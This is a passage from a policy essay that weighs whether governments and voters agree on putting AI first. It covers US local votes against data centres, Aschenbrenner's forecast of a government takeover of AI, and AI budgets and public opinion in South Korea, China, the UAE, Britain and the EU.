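Nobody seems to have published an explanation of the gap between 47 and 41, but different counting rules probably account for much of it. Lundry counts each of the four votes that Wilmington, Ohio, held on rezoning land for data centres, and he includes five measures about planning procedures that never mention data centres. Wilmington can't be the whole explanation, because *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) uses the total of 41 but gives Ohio 21 measures, the same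 number as Lundry. The gap hardly matters, since every count has the same exception, the small city of Harwood, North Dakota.

Lundry's breakdown is more useful than the totals.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
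| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

People objected most when the question was about data centres themselves, and were nearly evenly divided when it was about procedure. In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a proposed rule requiring a public hearing before the city approved any large industrial project. They were voting against a new procedure as much as for data centres.

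Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a yes vote would have allowed a data centre, so the results don't simply reflect a habit of voting yes or no. In Wilmington about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions. It also repeats a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in this figure, which is hard to check. If it is even roughly right, the spending did very little to change these voters' minds.

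The 47 votes cover only a small part of the country, with about 260,000 people taking part in total. Most of the measures reached the ballot because somebody was already worried about a data centre. A town whose residents welcomed one would have had little reason to hold a vote.

### Permits and governors

The restrictions have not stopped much construction so far. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027.

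One reason is that most bans apply only to future projects. National Law Review notes that state law often protects developments that already have approval, and that some of the November measures last only 180 days. Approved sites may become more valuable, because each new ban reduces the competition. A company that one town rejects can try another.

Many of the Ohio measures prohibit only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for smaller sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their largest projects face delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Small sites may suit a company answering customers' questions, but they would be a poor fit for a national project, because the 7.4-gigawatt training run that Berg and Ho imagined would need 296 sites of 25 megawatts.

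Some of the measures will be hard to reverse. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only voters can lift it early, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). More local votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.

State governments could do more than towns to slow construction, because a company can't avoid a statewide ban by moving to the next county. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many such centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt new approvals until the legislature deals with the issue. In Ohio, 71% of people in a Bowling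 Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell.

These are still promises, since Hinojosa doesn't take office until January 2027. Texas governors also have less direct authority than most governors. Separate commissions decide on power connections and environmental permits, and her predecessor appointed their members. She could replace them only gradually, so a complete pause would probably need the legislature's help.

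The table shows where money stops being enough.

| What a data centre needs | What money can do | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Buy it, usually for more than a farmer would pay | The council or voters who decide on zoning |
| Power | Pay for plants and lines | Utilities, state regulators and neighbours of the new lines |
| Permits | Pay for lawyers, studies and campaigns | Local and state officials, and sometimes voters |
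| Chips | Buy a place near the front of the queue | Manufacturers without spare capacity, many of them in Taiwan |

The federal government could get round some of these refusals. Local zoning generally doesn't bind it on its own land, and the Department of Energy owns several large sites. Congress could also limit towns' power to reject data centres, as it did for mobile-phone masts in 1996. But hardly anyone campaigned against phone masts then, whereas majorities in both parties now oppose a data centre in their community.

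### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AI between late 2026 and 2028. That period had just begun by early December 2026, but there was already some evidence about whether he was right.

| What he expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Partly. The commissioners proposed one in 2024, and Trump used the comparison for AI in science |
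| Congress provides trillions of dollars | About $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, possibly not all new |
| AI companies merge, more or less voluntarily | Six separate companies signed a voluntary accord |
| A few hundred researchers work at a secure site | No such site |

Companies are still building on the enormous scale Aschenbrenner forecast, but the government has not taken over the most advanced work. The Hugging Face break-in in July was the kind of shock he expected to prompt a takeover. Officials responded quickly, within three months, but they asked the companies to hire auditors and left them in charge of the technology.

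His forecast for the government has two years left to run, and the Super Intelligence Force may recommend something bolder in February. But the Congress elected in November sits until January 2029, so almost any vote on his trillions within the forecast period would need support from Democrats, many of whom have just won elections by campaigning against data centres. A Chinese breakthrough or a much worse attack could change their minds, but without one his forecast will probably fail.

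### Is consensus unnecessary?

Funding for AI development has not depended on political agreement so far. No legislature voted to spend 2.4% of GDP on data centres, and most Americans want AI developed carefully, but the companies are building anyway. They needed investors' confidence and a government that stayed out of their way.

Investors' confidence can disappear much faster than a national commitment. Kennedy's promise, for example, helped keep Apollo funded despite weak public support. If share prices fell and the four companies halved their planned spending, the government would need $362 billion to make up the difference. That is about 5% of annual federal spending and, as a share of GDP, three times Apollo's peak. Congress would have to approve the money, and House progressives have already proposed a resolution against a bailout.

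Privately funded companies also build what customers will pay for. They will train a model to write software for businesses, but they have less reason to build defences against biological weapons, or to delay a profitable product while they check it for dangers. Security hawks and safety advocates would change those priorities in different ways, but both would need the government to do it.

AI companies also can't rely on secrecy the way the Manhattan Project did. They can keep building on approved sites for a year or two, but after that they will need many more permits from officials who have seen the 2026 ballot results on data centres.

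## Is agreement easier to reach in other countries?

American companies can pay for AI without political agreement, but voters and officials can still refuse them land and permits. Far fewer people can refuse the leaders of China and the United Arab Emirates. Neither government needs voters' consent, so these countries are poor evidence about whether voters would put AI first. South Korea is a better test. Its two main parties both promised in 2025 to make the country a leading AI power, and they have since had to negotiate two national budgets.

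### What people call their country's biggest problem

There is little sign that the public ranks AI first in any country. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people or more in each of 107 countries, "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). People answered in their own words, and most answers fell into 12 categories, none of which was AI or technology. In the median country, 23% named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and 7% safety. The economy came first or tied for first in 71 countries.

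Some worry about AI may again be counted under answers such as work, but AI is still far from the near-total agreement that the same study found in two countries at war. In Ukraine 83% named safety and security, and in Israel 71% did. In both countries, fewer than 10% named any other single problem.

Concern about an issue can also rise without a matching change in conditions. Vigers and Reimnitz report in *U.K. Leads World in Concern About Migration* that 21% of Britons named immigration as the top issue, more than in any other country. Yet Britain's share of foreign-born residents is similar to that of the United States, Sweden and Norway, where far fewer people put immigration first. Gallup attributes such gaps to politics, history and the media. Campaigning alone could make AI a priority in the same way, though British politicians have mostly campaigned to reduce immigration.

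### Does China put AI first?

China's legislature adopted the country's 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The plan sets aims for ministries, provinces and state-owned companies until 2030. It promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), so the measures don't put AI first.

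The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*, but the plan has 62 chapters, on subjects from industry to Hong Kong. LexisNexis' *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline* (2026) lists 20 main targets. Seven concern people's livelihood, including jobs, health care and support for children and the elderly, and another is to cut carbon emissions per unit of GDP by 17%. The plan also aims to raise weak household spending and reverse a fall in foreign investment, according to China Briefing. AI is one of the plan's most prominent aims, and officials expect it to help with several others, but nothing in this list puts it above growth or social stability.

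China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" programme, which its cabinet set out in August 2025 to spread the use of AI across factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, describes the goal as integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The cabinet's own target was narrower, calling for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A shop where the staff have AI on their phones could count towards that target without changing how the shop runs.

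In *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), Li Yan, who directs an institute at a Beijing think tank with close ties to the state security ministry, explains the thinking behind wide use of AI. Like Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, Li rejects the Manhattan Project as a model because AI is useful in so many parts of society. Li adds that AI improves through repeated changes to data, algorithms and computing power, not through a single breakthrough. Li therefore expects a "protracted war" over the whole industry instead of a sprint, and thinks anyone relying on a central national platform would underestimate how widely innovation is spread.

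Li was criticising an American programme in an article for foreign readers, so the argument may not describe everything China is doing. The plan also includes very large computing clusters, which suit AGI research as well as wide use. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is trying to build AGI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous weapons. The safest reading is that China's government has publicly committed to wide use and has left companies free to pursue AGI.

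### Where people expect AI to do good

People in China say in polls that they are very optimistic about AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked about 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. But Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Most people would also take the question to be about phone apps and translation tools, not superintelligence.

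Criticising government policy can also be dangerous in China. Researchers can get round this with a list experiment. They give one randomly chosen group three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same three statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has revealed their opinion of it.

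Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick published two such experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party in 2024. More than 90% of people expressed support when asked directly, but the estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. Opinions about AI are less sensitive than opinions about the party, so people probably exaggerate them less. Even if they exaggerated just as much, Chinese respondents would still be more favourable to AI than Americans. A survey of this kind can measure enthusiasm for AI products, but not how many people would object to a data centre if objecting were safe.

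Polls in democracies avoid most of this problem. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China or the UAE, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was among the highest in the United States, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%, where most people chose "equally both". South Korean leaders therefore start with a public that is much less worried than the American public, though not especially eager.

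### South Korea's parties agree on the goal

South Korea held a presidential election in June 2025, six months after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and two months after he was removed from office. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025) called AI the most important campaign issue. Lee Jae-myung, the liberal candidate, promised to bring in around 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of AI investment. His conservative opponent, Kim Moon-soo, promised a public-private fund of the same size, and another conservative, Han Dong-hoon, promised 200 trillion won. The government's AI budget that year was only 3.6 trillion won, and experts doubted that any president could spend even 50 trillion won in one term.

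Both main candidates in South Korea's 2025 presidential election wanted the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *What do they stand for?* (2025) shows that only Lee began his list of ten pledges with AI, while Kim began with the wider economy and the middle class. Even in Lee's party, a policy chief said the election's "most urgent task" was to root out internal threats, meaning another attempt at martial law.

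Lee won, and in November 2025 he presented what he called the first budget of the AI era. He mentioned AI 28 times in 22 minutes and called it "our path to survival" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *President announces $506 billion budget for 2026 with focus on 'AI era'*, 2025). This is the language of securitisation, but Lee asked for money rather than emergency powers. He compared his plan to the motorways of Park Chung Hee, a conservative hero, and the internet networks of Kim Dae-jung, a liberal one. The conservatives boycotted the speech over a detention warrant for one of their members, which had nothing to do with AI (The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for bipartisan support for 2026 budget centered on AI push*, 2025).

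### Did the agreement survive the budget?

In both years the two parties reached a deal on the budget, and in both years AI spending was part of the argument.

| | Budget for 2026 | Budget for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending the government proposed | 10.1 trillion won | 21.3 trillion won, including chips and power supply |
| Share of the proposed budget | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Challenge to AI spending | AI programmes were among items cut by 4.3 trillion won | Conservatives sought deep cuts to 4.7 trillion won for frontier AI |
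| Final vote | 248 to 8, with 6 abstentions | 181 to 34, with 36 abstentions |

In the first deal, the parties cut 4.3 trillion won from AI programmes, policy funds and other items, and moved almost all of it to uses such as scholarships and disaster recovery for government computers, according to The Korea Herald's *Assembly passes budget for 2026 before legal deadline* (2025). AI programmes can't have lost much of their funding, because ZDNet Korea's *AI Budget Passes 10 Trillion Won* (2026) still put the government's AI budget at 10.1 trillion won the following April. The conservatives also dropped their demand to cut a national fund for new industries, including AI.

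The second budget was a harder test. On 2 November 2026 Lee asked for 21.3 trillion won for AI and chips, nearly twice the 2026 amount, including 4.7 trillion for a South Korean model that could match the best in the world, which he called "a national strategic asset" (Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*, 2026). Two days later, conservative members of the budget committee put the 4.7 trillion on a list for deep cuts. Song's *Next Year's Budget Is Beyond Saving* (2026) reports that they grouped it with money for cooperatives and described all of it as support for particular groups. They were accusing the government of favoritism, and did not argue that AI was dangerous or unimportant.

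Almost none of the money was cut. Nearly all the 4.7 trillion won was in the science ministry's budget, with 3.85 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. The ministry's total AI budget stayed at the 9.4 trillion won the government had proposed, according to Segye Ilbo's *Science Ministry's 2027 Budget Is 29.7 Trillion Won* (2026). By contrast, the land ministry's road budget fell by 15.1% and its rail budget by 4.5%, although its total budget grew.

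This is a large programme relative to the economy. The government expects a national debt of about 1,520 trillion won in 2027, or 48.3% of GDP, which implies GDP of about 3,150 trillion. The full 21.3 trillion is 0.7% of GDP, more than the 0.4% that Apollo took in its most expensive year. But much of it is for chip factories, electricity and water. Newspim's *Science Ministry Allots 9.4 Trillion Won to AI* (2026) states that the ministry's 9.4 trillion was 57% of all government AI spending, which puts the total at about 16.5 trillion, or 0.5% of GDP. The frontier model alone would take 0.15%. Defence would get 73.3 trillion, more than three times as much as AI and chips together.

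South Korea is therefore the closest thing to a democracy whose main parties agree on building AI, but the deals are limited evidence of agreement. Lee's party has a majority and could have passed the budget without the conservatives. The conservative floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sig, called the talks "a painful reminder of what it means to be a minority opposition party", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Budget reaches 825 trillion won after bipartisan deal* (2026).

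The other reason is that the AI boom is paying for the programme. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips for AI data centres worldwide, and taxes on their profits have grown so fast that the government expects almost no deficit in 2027, despite raising its spending by 12.8% (The Business Times' *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment*, 2026). The parties mainly disagreed about a new 162.3 trillion won "Future Fund" for this extra tax revenue, which the conservatives wanted to use to repay debt. They settled for somewhat less borrowing, more money for local governments and tighter parliamentary control of the fund. Lawmakers also added money for child care, school buildings and small businesses, and few of them had to tell voters that they would go without something because of AI.

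That could change, because memory-chip prices have long gone through booms and slumps. The programme may also disappoint. According to ZDNet Korea, the parliament's research institute found that most of the government's AI investment went to chips and hardware, and that officials measured success by how many processors they had bought. The institute thought South Korea had already fallen behind in large language models and would do better in robotics. Residents of Goyang and Gimpo, two cities near Seoul, have also fought plans for data centres.

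### The Emirates, Britain and the European Union

The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, before most governments had an AI policy. In 2025 Abu Dhabi, its richest emirate, committed 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to becoming the first government to use AI throughout its operations. It is also building a data-centre campus planned to use five gigawatts. Much of the other money comes through investment companies close to the ruling family, so no public budget shows the full amount. The country has no political parties, and its national council can only advise. AI may well be at or near the top of its rulers' priorities, but the country appears to agree mostly because no one else has the power to object.

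The British government accepted all 50 recommendations of its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, including a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. It later set aside £2 billion for the plan over several years, or roughly 0.02% of GDP a year. Ministers called economic growth their first priority and presented AI as a way to achieve it. The best-organised opposition came from musicians, writers and film-makers who did not want AI companies to train models on their work without permission. The House of Lords repeatedly voted in their favour in 2025 and held up a government bill for weeks. These artists were defending their rights and incomes, and many had no objection to AI research.

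In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, about three-quarters of it from private companies and investors. A month later it proposed up to €800 billion for defence. Both figures were amounts the Commission hoped others would spend, but they suggest that defence was the higher priority. The EU's best-known AI policy, the 2024 AI Act, is a set of restrictions that bans some uses of AI and regulates others. The Commission can't raise taxes for a crash programme, and major EU laws need the support of both the European Parliament and most of the 27 national governments.

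| | Where the government ranks AI | Public money | Who can organise against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Among the first of many aims | No single total, since provinces and state funds spend separately | Hardly anyone in public |
| South Korea | First on the ruling party's list for the 2027 budget | 0.5% to 0.7% of GDP in 2027 | Opposition parties, local governments, residents |
| UAE | At or near the top | Mostly outside public budgets | Nobody with formal power |
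| United Kingdom | A means to growth | About 0.02% of GDP a year | Parliament, creative industries, residents |
| European Union | Behind defence | Mostly a target for private money | National governments, Parliament, campaigners |

### Why the countries differ

Trust in government probably matters less than one might expect. South Korea's 2027 budget passed even though Lee's approval rating had fallen to a record low of 38.9% by the time his government announced it, according to Newsbeast's *South Korea Announces Budget of Half a Trillion Dollars*, which cites the Financial Times. A distrustful public may still be too angry with its government to support a national project. Gallup found that 15% of people who trusted at most one of five national institutions named politics as the biggest problem, against 8% of those who trusted four or five.

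Another explanation is that people in growing economies are more relaxed about new technology, but Gallup's figures give a reason to doubt that growth itself matters. Across countries, the share of people who called the economy the main problem had almost no correlation with recent GDP growth (0.11) and a clearer negative correlation with the share who lived comfortably on their income (−0.43). If attitudes to AI work similarly, a boom that enriches only two chip companies won't reassure most South Koreans. Lee seems to see this danger, since he told parliament that "growth for the few" must become "growth for all".

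Fear for jobs explains some of the pattern. In Gallup's study, only 4% of people in the median high-income country named work as the main problem, compared with 20% in lower-middle-income countries. Yet people in richer countries are generally more worried about AI. They may fear losing good office jobs to it, while people in poorer countries hope it will help them get one. South Korea is rich and has many office workers, so its people should be worried too, but the country also earns more from selling AI hardware than almost any other.

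The number of people or institutions that can block a policy best explains what governments do, as opposed to what people think. South Korea has one legislative chamber, which the president's party controls. Under the constitution, lawmakers also need the government's consent to add to the budget. An American president would need 60 votes in the Senate for a similar programme. Opponents in South Korea can still win concessions. Local governments objected to the Future Fund because it would have taken tax revenue that normally goes to them. The final agreement gave them an extra 10.8 trillion won, more than twice what the government planned to spend on its frontier model.
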